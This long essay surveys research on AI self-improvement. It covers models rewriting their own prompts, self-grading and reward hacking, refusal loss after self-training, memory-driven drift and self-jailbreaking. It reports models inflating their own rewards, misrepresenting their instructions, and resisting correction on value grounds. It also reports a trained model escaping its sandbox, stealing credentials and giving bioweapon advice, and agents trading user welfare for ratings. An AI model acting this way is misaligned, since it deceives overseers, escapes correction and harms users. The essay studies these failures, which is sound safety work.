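GPT-5.1's new prompts lost to their predecessors 8 to 3. The new prompts had grown from roughly 800 words to 2,400, and the judge tended to prefer the shorter, more concrete answers that the older prompts produced. A fair coin tossed 11 times would split at least this unevenly about 23% of the time, so the result suggests that GPT-5.1 made itself worse but doesn't establish it. There was little sign of the improvement that GPT-5.1 believed it was making.

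None of GPT-4o's 20 comparisons produced a stable preference. Stroganov concludes that the model kept rewriting its prompt without changing its answers. That may be right, but GPT-4o also judged the comparisons, and it may have missed real differences. If it had been guessing at random, its two verdicts on each pair would have agreed about half the time. To disagree in all 20 cases, it must have been choosing almost entirely by position. A second judge, the same model without any self-written prompt, gave similar results but could easily share this habit. People or a different model would have to read the answers to settle the question.

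Most of the Claude models' wins came from their first commit, which replaced an empty prompt. Only six comparisons tested their later changes, and the results split evenly between better, worse and undecided. But even the first commit wasn't reliably an improvement. Across the five models, it beat having no prompt in 9 of 16 comparisons and lost in 5.

The models gave no sign of knowing how uncertain their own tests were. Stroganov searched 631 notes from the improvement runs, including explanations of commits, evaluations and declarations that the work was finished. He found none in which a model treated a test result as possible noise, and no model repeated a test to check. A draft that is no better than the current prompt can easily look better in a single conversation by chance. The Claude models stopped early on the same kind of evidence on which the others continued. This limited the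 number of changes, but it doesn't prove that the Claude models could tell good changes from bad ones.

The choice of test questions also matters because a model can only notice a change in behaviour that it tests. In the improvement runs, between 50% and 87% of each model's test conversations contained routine requests, such as asking for an explanation. Requests with both a harmless and a harmful reading never made up more than 8%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o used none. In multi-turn conversations, the models could push back against a first answer. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 7 of 9 such conversations and GPT-4o in none of 162. A new prompt that weakened refusals could have passed most of these tests.

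GPT-5.1 checked refusals, in one case by asking its candidate for instructions to make weapons. The candidate refused, but the request triggered a content-policy warning from OpenAI. The warning did not stop the research, but a provider's safeguards may discourage tests that would reveal a loss of safety during self-repair.

### Values in the prompts

Stroganov had a language model split the first and last prompt of each run into single statements and label the values each one expressed. Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared in at least five of every model's nine runs, and were present from the first prompt onwards. Helpfulness fell just short because it appeared in only four of GPT-4o's runs. Acknowledging uncertainty was common in the two Claude models and GPT-5.1 but rare in the other three models.

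No model adopted deception, manipulation, harm or the pursuit of power as a value. The freedom runs are the most interesting because nothing steered the models towards good aims. Stroganov searched all 134 prompts from those runs for terms such as "overthrow" and "enslave" and found none of them. The word "harm" occurred only in passages about refusing, avoiding harm or supporting someone in a crisis.

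These values probably came from the models' original training. Stroganov asked five of the models about their values directly, with no system prompt and no rewriting. Each model's final prompts resembled its own answers more than any other model's answers, though the differences were small, between 0.03 and 0.17 on a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1.

Values also disappeared from the prompts. Stroganov tracked four core families of words, for honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty, through every committed prompt. In 22 of the 54 runs, at least one family present in one prompt was missing from the next. The Claude models lost words by condensing their prompts. In one happiness run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from a prompt of 269 words to one of eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The shorter prompt doesn't mention helpfulness or uncertainty.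 Gemini-3 Pro and GPT-4o kept adding and removing value words at a fairly constant rate, so a loss in one of their prompts was not necessarily permanent.

The count of 22 could be too high or too low. A family counted as present if any of its word stems appeared anywhere in the prompt, and the stems for safety included "harm", "risk" and "protect". This method would miss the loss in a prompt that dropped its safety rule but warned of a financial risk, and would wrongly record a loss in a prompt that kept the rule but expressed it in unlisted words.

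The happiness directive had a more obvious effect. On average, 99% of the prompts in a model's improvement runs mentioned the user, compared with 31% in its happiness runs. For the Claude models, Grok-4 and GPT-4o, the happiness figure was below 10%. In one run, GPT-4o also stopped describing itself as an AI. It wrote in an early prompt that, as an AI, it did not experience emotions in the human sense. By the tenth prompt it no longer mentioned AI, and the later prompts read like advice on human wellness.

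The directive made the model's own happiness the goal, not the user's, so a model could reasonably leave the user out of its prompts. The directive did not ask for this, though, and two models kept mentioning the user, Gemini-3 Pro in almost every prompt and GPT-5.1 in about three-quarters. GPT-5.1 instead filled its prompts with permissions for itself, such as to feel glad or to stop without second-guessing, until one prompt reached 2,813 words. Pursuing a single aim can evidently push other concerns out of a prompt, though how far depends on the model.

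### Stated values and conduct

These findings are about what the prompts contained. Stroganov did not give the models a standard set of harmful requests before and after the rewriting, or test how honestly they reported uncertainty.

The values stated in a prompt are weak evidence of how a model behaves. GPT-4o's prompt kept its language about honesty through a hundred rewrites, yet the blind comparison detected no effect of those rewrites on the model's answers. If large changes to the wording have no visible effect, the wording is a poor guide to what the model does. A value can also disappear from the prompt but remain in the weights. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with eight words of instructions still has all its training, including whatever it learned about refusing. The scores also depend on how values are counted. Safety scored lower as a value for the Claude models because they tended to write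 about it as a rule to follow, while other models described it as something they cared about. That difference in phrasing is not evidence that Claude behaved less safely.

A model's description of its own instructions can be false. In one test, a copy of Claude Opus 4.5 recommended changing its prompt, claiming that the word "sycophancy" appeared in it several times when it did not appear at all. When the tester pointed this out, the copy admitted that it had made up a plausible criticism. Someone who asks a model whether its values have changed may get an equally unreliable answer.

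The experiment is also limited as evidence about self-repair because no run asked a model to fix a named flaw. Without one, we can't separate the changes a repair required from its side effects. If a freedom run drops its words about uncertainty, the model may have intended that change. The 54 runs show how instructions can change when a model chooses its own goals, but they don't show value drift as a side effect of repair. A closer test would be to give a model a prompt with a known fault, such as excessive caution about medical questions, tell it to correct that fault, and compare its behaviour on unrelated harmful requests before and after.

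### Models that edit values they were given

Stroganov's models began with an empty page, so they had no written values to lose. Other experiments start with values that people supplied. The most careful of these shows that such text can meaningfully change a model's behavior, at least when writing programs.

Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, gave a coding agent short statements based on Schwartz's theory of basic human values, a widely used scheme that arranges values in opposing pairs, such as openness to change and conservation. The openness statement included an instruction to prefer bold transformations to safe, small adjustments. The agent, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, spent 15 sessions of up to half an hour improving a program for one of six tasks, such as packing circles into a square or playing the puzzle game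 2048. It kept its code and notes between sessions but no memory of the conversation. In the main experiment, the researchers restored the original values before every session and ran each combination of task and values ten times.

They compared the results with Cliff's delta,

δ = P(X > Y) − P(X < Y)

where X is the score of a randomly chosen run with one set of values and Y is the score of a run with another. It is 0 if neither set has an advantage and 1 if every run with the first set beats every run with the second. For openness against conservation, δ was 0.58 over all six tasks. Ignoring ties, this means that the openness run scored higher in about 79% of pairs. On one programming-contest problem δ was 1, so all ten openness runs beat all ten conservation runs. Irrelevant text of similar length made no detectable difference compared with a statement that the agent had no values, so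 the effect seems to depend on what the statements say. The agents also wrote programs that differed in size, complexity and method.

In a variation on this experiment, Liang and colleagues let the agent revise its values. The differences in performance between the starting values shrank, because agents that started with the best-performing values did worse than before and those that started with the worst-performing ones did better. They take this as a reason to keep people involved in designing values. The result supports that advice for someone who has already found good values, since the agent's edits lost part of the benefit, but the edits helped when the starting values were poor.

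It is less clear what happened to the values. The agents may have moved every statement towards the model's own habits, which would fit the resemblance that Stroganov found between self-written prompts and untouched models. Or the edits may have weakened each statement, so that it had less influence in either direction. Scores alone can't separate these explanations. The values also concerned ways of working on a program, so a lower score at packing circles doesn't show that an agent became less ethical. The narrower finding that carries over is that designers cannot count on a value to keep having its effect if the agent is free to rewrite it.

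Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, tested values closer to those that developers worry about. In *What Happens When AI Aligns Itself?*, Naam (2026) describes an experiment in which models edited the documents that define their guiding principles. Every model added rules to make itself more honest, to protect people from harm more diligently, and to put the wellbeing of users and society above that of the company that created it. Naam calls the experiment surprisingly positive, but he also warns about Anthropic and loss of control.

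Such a document can have more influence than a system prompt. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its models, and the company uses it in training. An edit to it could therefore affect the models' weights if Anthropic adopted the edit and trained on the result. Models already have some part in writing the document, since several Claude models are listed as authors, but people at the company decide what goes in.

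Naam's first two findings agree with Stroganov's. Models that can write their own principles tend to write about honesty and avoiding harm. Like Stroganov's, these findings are about the text of the rules, and adding a rule about honesty does not by itself make a model more honest.

The third finding is harder to judge. A model that ranks society above its developer has more grounds for refusing the developer's instructions. Claude starts with some of this freedom. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and security, Claude's constitution lets it refuse even Anthropic's instructions if it finds them sufficiently unethical. More of this freedom would look like an improvement to anyone who worries mainly about what a powerful company might do with an obedient model. Naam (2026), for example, argues in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* that concentrated power is the greatest risk and that people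 should have their AIs check one another.

Developers also give instructions to correct mistakes, and a rule that puts the public's wellbeing above the company's could interfere with this. Suppose a model wrongly believes that a certain medicine is dangerous, and its developer tries to retrain it. The rule would give the model a reason to resist, which would seem like a good one given its false belief.

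## Training experiments in which a model grades itself

In the essay-editing loop, a lenient grade stopped affecting the model when the conversation ended. When the grade is used to train the model, the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever behavior received it.

### From a grade to new weights

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights so that outputs with a high reward become more likely. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, used one of its simplest forms. In each round, the model writes an answer y to a task and then a grade g for that answer, between 0 and 1. The training program compares the reward with a baseline b, which is a running average of recent rewards, and moves the weights in the direction

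(reward − b) × ∇ log p(y, g)

Here p(y, g) is the probability the model gave to this answer and grade, and ∇ log p(y, g) is the change in the weights that raises that probability fastest. The update makes both the answer and the grade more likely if the reward is above the baseline, and less likely if it is below.

In self-grading, the reward is the model's own grade, g. Suppose a model writes answers of constant quality, grading nine in ten of them 0.6 and the rest 1.0. The average reward is 0.64. A grade of 1.0 is 0.36 above the average, so the update makes it more likely, while a grade of 0.6 is 0.04 below and becomes less likely. These changes don't depend on whether the answers are good. Once the model grades everything 1.0, the average is also 1.0, so the difference is zero and the model stops learning from its grades.

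### When inflating the grade beats doing the task

Africa and Ting call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains stimulated themselves instead of looking for food. They treat it as the kind of reward hacking in which a model interferes with the measurement of its reward. They prove that it is the best strategy under three conditions: inflating always earns the maximum reward of 1, honest work earns at most some average r below 1, and the model can inflate in every round. Then

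Q(inflate) − Q(work) ≥ 1 − r > 0

where Q is the total reward the model can expect if it takes that action now and acts in the best way afterwards. Each later round counts for a fraction γ of the one before.

For example, suppose honest work earns 0.6 on average and γ is 0.9. A model that inflates in every round collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If it works honestly once and inflates from then on, it collects 0.6 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.6. If it always works honestly, it collects 6. A single round of honesty therefore lowers the total by 0.4, which is 1 − r. On a harder task where honest work earns only 0.2, it would lower the total by 0.8.

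The proof concerns the best strategy, which a training run may not find. Inflation is unusually easy to find, though, because a model only has to write a higher number. The proof also allows the model to keep doing the task well, since a good answer can carry an inflated grade too, but a good answer then earns no more than a bad one.

An outside check can keep the first condition from holding. If a checker catches a share q of inflated grades and replaces them with zero, inflating yields 1 − q on average. In the example, honest work would yield more than inflating once the checker caught more than 40% of inflated grades.

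### Grades without accuracy

Africa and Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: single-digit arithmetic, deciding whether a film review was positive, and summarising a news article in one sentence. They compared three versions of the training. In the first, the model graded itself and the grade was the reward. In the second, it graded itself in response to the same prompt, but the reward was an external score. In the control, it did not grade itself, and the external score was the reward. The two self-grading versions differ only in whether the grade determines the reward, so any difference in their results must come from that.

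With the link in place, Llama's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. The control model reached about 0.20 on both. The average grade exceeded the average accuracy by about 0.92 on summaries but only 0.20 on film reviews. Africa and Ting suggest that an ambiguous task makes honest work an unreliable way to earn reward, so the model learns earlier in training to give itself high grades, which guarantee reward. Mistral inflated its arithmetic grades but still answered 75% of the problems correctly, so inflating grades does not always stop a model from doing the task.

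When the grade no longer affected the reward, the gap between self-grades and external scores on summaries fell from 0.92 to about 0.55. On the other two tasks it was close to zero or negative, so the models graded themselves about right or too harshly. The link between grade and reward accounts for only about two-fifths of the gap on summaries. Some of the remainder may not be overconfidence, because the external score for summaries was ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference summary, and a good sentence can share few of them. But some overconfidence is to be expected, because cutting the link removes the incentive to inflate grades without adding one to grade accurately. To add that incentive, training would have to reward grades for matching an outside score.

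A repair should protect fair self-grading, so this may be a case of collateral value drift. But the experiment covered only two small models and the tasks they trained on, so it doesn't show whether a model that learned to overrate its summaries would also overrate its code.

Giving the grading to another model doesn't remove the problem. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a case from ordinary training, in which a model was trained to predict what a computer would display after a command and a separate language model judged the predictions. The model learned to insert praise into its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised its score without making the predictions more accurate. The team responded by basing part of the reward on automatic checks that praise could not influence, requiring exact matches where the output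 was predictable, and hiding the model's reasoning from the judge.

### Rewards for confidence and agreement

A model can also grade itself without writing a grade. Some methods reward it for confidence, on the theory that a model is usually more certain when it is right. Others have it answer each question several times and reward the answers that agree with the majority. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested both approaches on mathematics problems and found that performance improved at first, then collapsed.

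The experiments measured confidence in two ways. Entropy is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on a few possible next fragments of text, and self-certainty is high when its probabilities are far from evenly spread. When agreement was the reward, the model wrote eight answers to each question, and each answer that matched the most common one earned a reward of 1. The table gives scores for one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, before and after the collapse.

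| Test (% correct) | Untrained | Self-certainty | Low entropy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 71.2 | 68.4 → 2.8 | 76.6 → 2.8 | 73.4 → 2.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 26.2 | 44.8 → 3.3 | 82.8 → 2.4 | 64.1 → 4.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (writing programs) | 11.0 | 25.9 → 14.2 | 26.4 → 18.6 | 26.2 → 24.4 |
| CRUX (understanding programs) | 38.9 | 50.1 → 8.1 | 50.8 → 31.8 | 53.0 → 52.8 |
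| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 47.2 | 48.8 → 29.7 | 50.2 → 28.1 | 51.1 → 50.2 |

All three rewards ruined the mathematics scores. Rewarding confidence also lowered the coding and general knowledge scores, although all the training questions were mathematical. Rewarding agreement barely changed the coding and general knowledge scores, which stayed above the untrained model's.

The models' answers help explain the difference. A model trained for low entropy repeated "Simplify the next fraction" until it reached the length limit. Once a phrase has repeated a few times, the next word is almost certain, so repetition is an easy way to earn the reward. In one problem, the model trained for agreement worked correctly through the fractions, added 109 and 33 to get 142, and then gave 0 as its final answer. The eight attempts at any question agree perfectly if they all end in 0.

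A reward for confidence depends on every fragment the model writes, so the hack changed how it wrote in general. A reward for agreement depends only on the final answer, which these models had to put in a marked box, and the hack could be limited to that box. The mathematics tests score only the boxed answer, so a score of 2.8% doesn't mean that the model had lost its mathematical ability. The coding and general-knowledge tests don't score a boxed answer and could not have detected the hack. A hack can therefore look local because it changes one small part of the output, because the other tests ignore that part, or both.

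Zhang and colleagues did not test refusals or honesty, but the same reasoning should apply to them. A habit tied to one answer format should have little effect on how a model responds to a request for help with a crime, but a habit of giving whatever answer earns approval could change that response and almost any other.

Their most reliable remedy was to take the majority answer from a copy of the model that updates more slowly. After each step, this copy moves between 0.01% and 1% of the way towards the model in training, so a new trick cannot immediately change the labels that reward it. With this remedy, the same Qwen model rose to 77.8% on MATH500 and 52.8% on general knowledge without collapsing. Training on the correct answers gave 83.6% and 55.4%. Another remedy, which took the majority answer from a reworded version of each question, prevented collapse on a different set of problems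 but not on this one.

### The case for self-reward

The slow-teacher result shows that self-reward can improve a model, and there is a theory of why it might. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse training in which the reward for a response is the logarithm of the probability the model already gives it. In each round, the model writes two responses to each of n prompts and trains on the difference between their rewards. Fu and colleagues show that after T rounds, the share of prompts on which the model gives its own favourite response a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most about

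(1 / (γδ√n)) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The starting model enters through κ₀, the average of one divided by the probability of its favourite response. If that probability is always 0.01, κ₀ is 100. The second term in the brackets shrinks exponentially with more rounds, so an uncertain start matters less and less. The first term remains, but using four times as many prompts per round halves its contribution.

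The result assumes that the set of models training can reach includes the ideal one for this reward. It also assumes that, in every round and on every prompt, the favourite response has a probability of at least c and a log-probability that exceeds that of any other response by at least γ. The minimum probability c is a demanding requirement for long texts. If each fragment has a probability of 0.9, a response of 100 fragments has a probability of about 0.00003. Then 1/√c is nearly 200, and cancelling that factor alone would take almost 40,000 prompts per round.

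The bound concerns the model's confidence in the response it gives most often, not whether that response is correct. Greater confidence helps when the most common response is usually right. Suppose that on 70 of 100 questions, a model gives the right answer 60% of the time. On the other 30, it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. Its average accuracy is 51%. If training makes it always give its most common answer to each question, its accuracy rises to 70%, but it now gets those 30 questions wrong every time instead of 70% of the time.

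Hwang and Hwang's *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) describes much the same convergence as a failure. In its basic model, an answer's reward is the probability that another attempt agrees with it. On one of the 30 questions, the most common answer is wrong and has a reward of 0.5, while the right answer has a reward of 0.3. If the remaining 20% of attempts all give a third answer, the average reward is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. The wrong answer is above this average and the right one is below it, so training makes the wrong answer more likely.

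A bonus for rare answers can stop the right answer from disappearing. In Hwang and Hwang's test on MATH-500, such a bonus prevented collapse and made it more likely that at least one of 32 attempts was correct, but it made a single attempt less likely to be correct. They also prove that encouragement which treats all answers alike cannot change their order, so turning a wrong majority into a right one requires information about which answer is correct.

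The theory is therefore compatible with the collapse, because a model that answered 0 to every question with complete confidence would satisfy the conclusion of Fu and colleagues' theorem. Self-reward seems most useful for a model that already favours the right answer and needs to give it more consistently, but it is a poor way to repair mistakes the model makes confidently.

### Hacking and broader misbehaviour

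In most of the experiments so far, learning to exploit a reward harmed accuracy or fair grading. The main evidence on whether it also affects other values comes from models trained on outside rewards, such as software tests, rather than their own grades. This evidence is relevant to self-repair because a model that writes its own tests can learn to exploit them too.

The clearest cases come from models that researchers built to cheat. Anthropic had already studied how specification gaming could develop into worse behaviour in a controlled setting. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat in the company's own coding environments then misbehaved in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with four open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production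 RL*.

Two Olmo models and two GPT-OSS models were trained on programming problems with three loopholes, one of which let a program exit with a success code before the tests had run. In some runs, the models learned about the loopholes from a prompt that also told them not to cheat. In others, they learned about them from about 70,000 invented documents. Copies of the models were trained with the loopholes closed for comparison. All four models learned to cheat when the prompt described the loopholes. After training on the documents alone, the Olmo models learned to cheat but the GPT-OSS models did not.

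Cheating can evidently spread to other misbehaviour, but in these models the effect was uneven and often small. In one of the worst runs, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model misbehaved in 12.8% of cases on average across six tests. It framed a colleague 65% of the time in one test, but averaged only about 2.4% on the other five. The copy trained without loopholes had also drifted slightly, which makes it harder to attribute the misbehaviour to cheating. The larger Olmo model did misbehave significantly more than its comparison copy. In two of the four models, the documents alone increased misbehaviour before any reinforcement learning.

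*Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a later, more extreme example. Anthropic trained a large model, "Hacker-Opus", in many of its real training environments that were open to reward hacks. The company considered this a plausible proxy for a real training run without its usual efforts to prevent hacking. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other systems to obtain an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and gave advice on building biological weapons.

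A model could steal an answer key out of a strong habit of pursuing scores. That habit is a weaker explanation for giving advice on weapons, which earns no obvious reward and looks more like a change in values. To attribute the advice to the hacking, researchers would have to compare the model with a copy trained the same way but with the loopholes closed. Even then, the result would show what can happen when hacking goes unchecked, not how often it happens in ordinary training.

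### Evidence from ordinary training

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used a setup closer to ordinary training in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took several saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single run of reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities. Unlike the public model, these versions had no safety training.

The researchers tested whether the models followed the grader, meaning whatever scores their work, when it disagreed with the user or the developer. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader preferred a certain programming style and the company's leadership preferred the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The grader gap is how much more often the first copy used that style than the second. If the first copy used it in 80% of programs and the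 second in 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour.

The gap tended to grow as training went on. Gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed small, so the models had not simply become more obedient to everyone. The same pattern appeared in tests of honesty. In one, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. The model's belief about what the grader rewarded had a much larger effect on whether it kept its promise late in training than early in training.

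This is some of the best evidence that training on rewards can affect a value, because honesty had become more conditional. It doesn't show that the model had started to cheat habitually. Højmark and colleagues distinguish reward-seeking, which means acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards, from reward hacking. A model can skip difficult tests out of habit without considering the grader, and a reward-seeking model can behave well if it believes the grader rewards good behaviour. The two seem to be related, however. In a version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to hack, the grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original. A version of Kimi K2.5 trained to hack changed much less.

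Reward-seeking also makes a repair harder to verify, because a model can pass an honesty test just by doing what the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against misbehaviour may change only what the model believes about the grader. In general, penalising the content of a model's reasoning may change its wording without changing the model's conduct.

Anthropic investigated its production models after four incidents in which they gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. In the worst, Claude Mythos 5 kept describing the internet as simulated despite clear evidence that it was real. Anthropic found no single cause for this biased reasoning. The behaviour appeared during reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on, so the training environments probably did not directly encourage it. It had generally declined in newer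 models, and adding more environments designed to teach good behaviour reduced it further. The company also reports that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

These findings don't contradict each other, because they concern different tendencies, biased reasoning and reward-seeking, and different models, o3 and Claude. Together they suggest that reinforcement learning can strengthen some bad tendencies while leaving others unchanged, and that the outcome depends on what else is in the training.

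## Refusals before and after self-improvement

When a model trains itself to get better at mathematics or programming, it usually refuses fewer harmful requests afterwards, even though nothing in the training concerns safety. Refusals tend to rise when the training includes examples of safe behaviour or rewards for it. Few experiments show whether it matters that the model wrote the training material itself.

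### Models trained on their own tasks

Shao and colleagues tested six models that had already gone through self-training. Four came from Absolute Zero, a method in which a model invents programming puzzles, solves them and learns from the results through reinforcement learning. A program checks the solutions by running them, so the model can't inflate its own scores. These four started from Qwen2.5 models with 7 or 14 billion parameters, two general and two specialised in code. The fifth model, AgentGen, trained on planning tasks in computer-generated environments. The sixth, SEAgent, operates a computer and practises on tasks that get harder as it improves.

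The Absolute Zero models received 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, 300 from HEx-PHI and more than 21,000 from SALAD-Bench. The two code models also received 160 RedCode-Gen requests for malicious programs.

| Starting model | HarmBench (safe) | HEx-PHI (safe) | SALAD-Bench (safe) | RedCode-Gen (refused) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, 7B | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | – |
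| General, 14B | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | – |
| Code, 7B | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Code, 14B | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

All 14 scores fell. On HarmBench, the standard error of each change is about 3.4 points, so the smallest fall, 4.5 points, could be chance. On SALAD-Bench, the standard error is about 0.4 points, and scores fell by between 5.7 and 9.4 points.

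A general loss of ability can't explain these results, because the models got much better at mathematics. The 14B code model's score on one set of competition problems rose from 54.8% to 78.6%. But greater ability may explain part of the fall on HEx-PHI, which counts an answer as unsafe only if it fully carries out the request. A more capable model could therefore score worse without being any more willing to comply. RedCode-Gen's refusal rate, which fell furthest, doesn't have this problem.

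To see when the loss occurred, Shao and colleagues ran Absolute Zero themselves on the two 7B models for 200 steps and tested them on HarmBench every ten steps. Safety declined gradually over the whole run. SEAgent also became less safe, completing an unsafe action on 39.5% of 140 risky computer tasks before self-training and 55.3% afterwards. For example, it initially refused to edit a frightening picture into a video to scare viewers, but did so after self-training. The rate of unsafe actions rose from 18% to 71% on tasks involving phishing websites and fell from 44% to 13% on those involving CAPTCHAs (tests meant to keep bots out), though each category had only about a dozen tasks.

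The Absolute Zero models were not very safe to begin with, and two of them had never had the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) instead tests three assistant models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. They refused 96% to 99% of harmful requests at first, and about 70% to 75% after 500 steps of self-training with Absolute Zero or a similar method. Most of the drop came in the first 200 steps, after which the refusal rate levelled off.

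Shao and colleagues looked for a cause in the 7B code model's training data, but found only ordinary programming tasks. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model to imitate the correct solutions from the self-training. The copy's safe rate on HarmBench was 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after the usual reinforcement learning and 70.5% for the original model. They suspect that the pressure to perform well on tasks is a root cause, though the geometry of the weight updates may also matter. The experiment shows that harmless data can be enough to weaken safety, even without reinforcement learning. But both versions learned from the model's own solutions, so it doesn't show whether solutions from another source would also weaken safety. Kaplan's finding that training on correct medical advice cut refusals suggests that they might.

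### Memories of past work

Refusals can also fall when the weights stay the same. SE-Agent, a programming agent, keeps a memory of its past attempts and the strategies that worked. Shao and colleagues ran it with Qwen3-Coder-480B for three rounds on 50 real software problems, and its success rate on such problems rose from 46% to 60%. They then gave it the 160 requests for malicious programs. Its refusal rate was 99.4% without the memory and 54.4% with it, while the share of requests that produced a successful attack rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases with the memory, the agent didn't refuse but its attack failed, presumably because the code was incomplete or useless.

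The two conditions differed in their prompts as well as their memories. The original prompt just called the model a helpful coding assistant, while the later one also encouraged it to use strategies from earlier successful tasks to complete the current one. That encouragement alone might reduce refusals, whatever the memories contained, and no control tested this. The prompt's wording clearly had some influence on refusals. When the researchers told the agent to treat its memories only as references and decide independently, refusals recovered to 66.9% and attack success fell to 13.1%, with no loss in programming performance. Another model, Qwen2.5-72B, refused 36.3% of the same requests under one starting setup and 46.3% under another, before it had gained any experience.

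Other experiments tested whether memories lead an agent to pursue good ratings at the user's expense. In a simulation of customer service, an agent behaved stably for dozens of rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it was offering refunds to customers who hadn't asked for them. The test had only ten questions, but the cause is fairly clear from the log. In 40 further cases, the researchers wrote memories in which bad actions had earned good ratings. The agents then acted badly in 71.8% of cases on average, compared with none when they had no memory. Because the researchers wrote these misleading records, the results don't show how often agents would create such records themselves. Some agents also resisted the records, as when Claude Sonnet 4 told a user with a gunshot wound to get emergency care even though such advice had earned poor ratings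 in its memory.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) also reports that agents with fixed weights became less safe, this time after harmless web and household tasks. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) compares changes to weights with changes to memory in groups of agents that learn only from one another. Both kinds of change made the agents easier to manipulate and less truthful. With changes to memory, resistance to manipulation fell more slowly, but truthfulness fell faster.

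### Alignment tipping

*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) studied how an agent's record of past rewards can override its training. Like SE-Agent, the agents kept the same weights and read a growing history. The experiments measured tool use, collusion and loyalty to an assigned role, but not refusals.

In the tool-use experiment, a model could solve a mathematics problem by reasoning alone, which deducted 0.2 units, or with a programming tool, which deducted 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The tool was therefore worth using only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 42 percentage points (0.5/1.2) on an easy problem or 10 points (0.5/5) on a hard one. Skipping it on easy problems was usually sensible. The models saw up to five easy problems before the hard ones.

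| Model | Tool use on hard problems, after 0 and 5 easy ones | Accuracy on hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% → 24.8% | 54.8% → 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on preferred answers | 59.2% → 28.7% | 62.4% → 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained by reinforcement | 57.3% → 17.2% | 59.2% → 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% → 47.1% | 32.5% → 25.5% |

The two models with extra training in tool use lost the most accuracy, and both ended up slightly less accurate than the untrained one. The experiment did not include a history of hard problems or of unrelated text, so some of the loss may be due only to a longer prompt.

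The collusion experiment had eight agents and three rounds. An agent that colluded gained 20% if enough others joined in and lost 20% if they didn't, while an agent that stayed out kept what it had. Training had made the agents less willing to collude. When two or four colluders were enough for success, early successes led others to collude. When success required six or eight, collusion often fell almost to zero after early failures. Experience can strengthen the trained behaviour as well as weaken it, depending on what is rewarded. "Collusion" may be too strong a word, since the agents in one published example describe their choice as whether to share information.

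The third experiment was more reassuring because it showed that training can withstand the effects of experience. Agents bargained over a number, with some assigned to push it up and the others to push it down. GPT-4.1-mini and the untrained Qwen model increasingly abandoned their roles over six rounds, but a Qwen model trained to follow its role kept violations consistently low.

### Self-jailbreaking

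A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its own safety rules, often by giving a harmful request an innocent-looking purpose. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) found that models can supply such a purpose themselves. The user asks for something harmful without disguising it. In its reasoning, the model recognises the harm, then assumes without evidence that the request is harmless or hypothetical, and complies.

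Researchers tested nine models with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, all trained to reason about mathematics, science or code. Before that training, the models fulfilled fewer than 5% of 313 harmful requests. Afterwards, they fulfilled 60% to 95%. An answer counted as harmful even if it gave only one useful detail, so these rates include some weak answers. In 20% to 60% of the cases where a model fulfilled a request, it first gave itself an excuse in its reasoning, so the remaining cases need another explanation.

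The models could still recognise harm. When Yong and Bach asked them to classify the same requests as safe or unsafe, the models labelled 95% to 99% of them unsafe. This check used only harmful requests, though, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%. The models' reasoning is better evidence, since in more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases they correctly described the request there as harmful or illegal.

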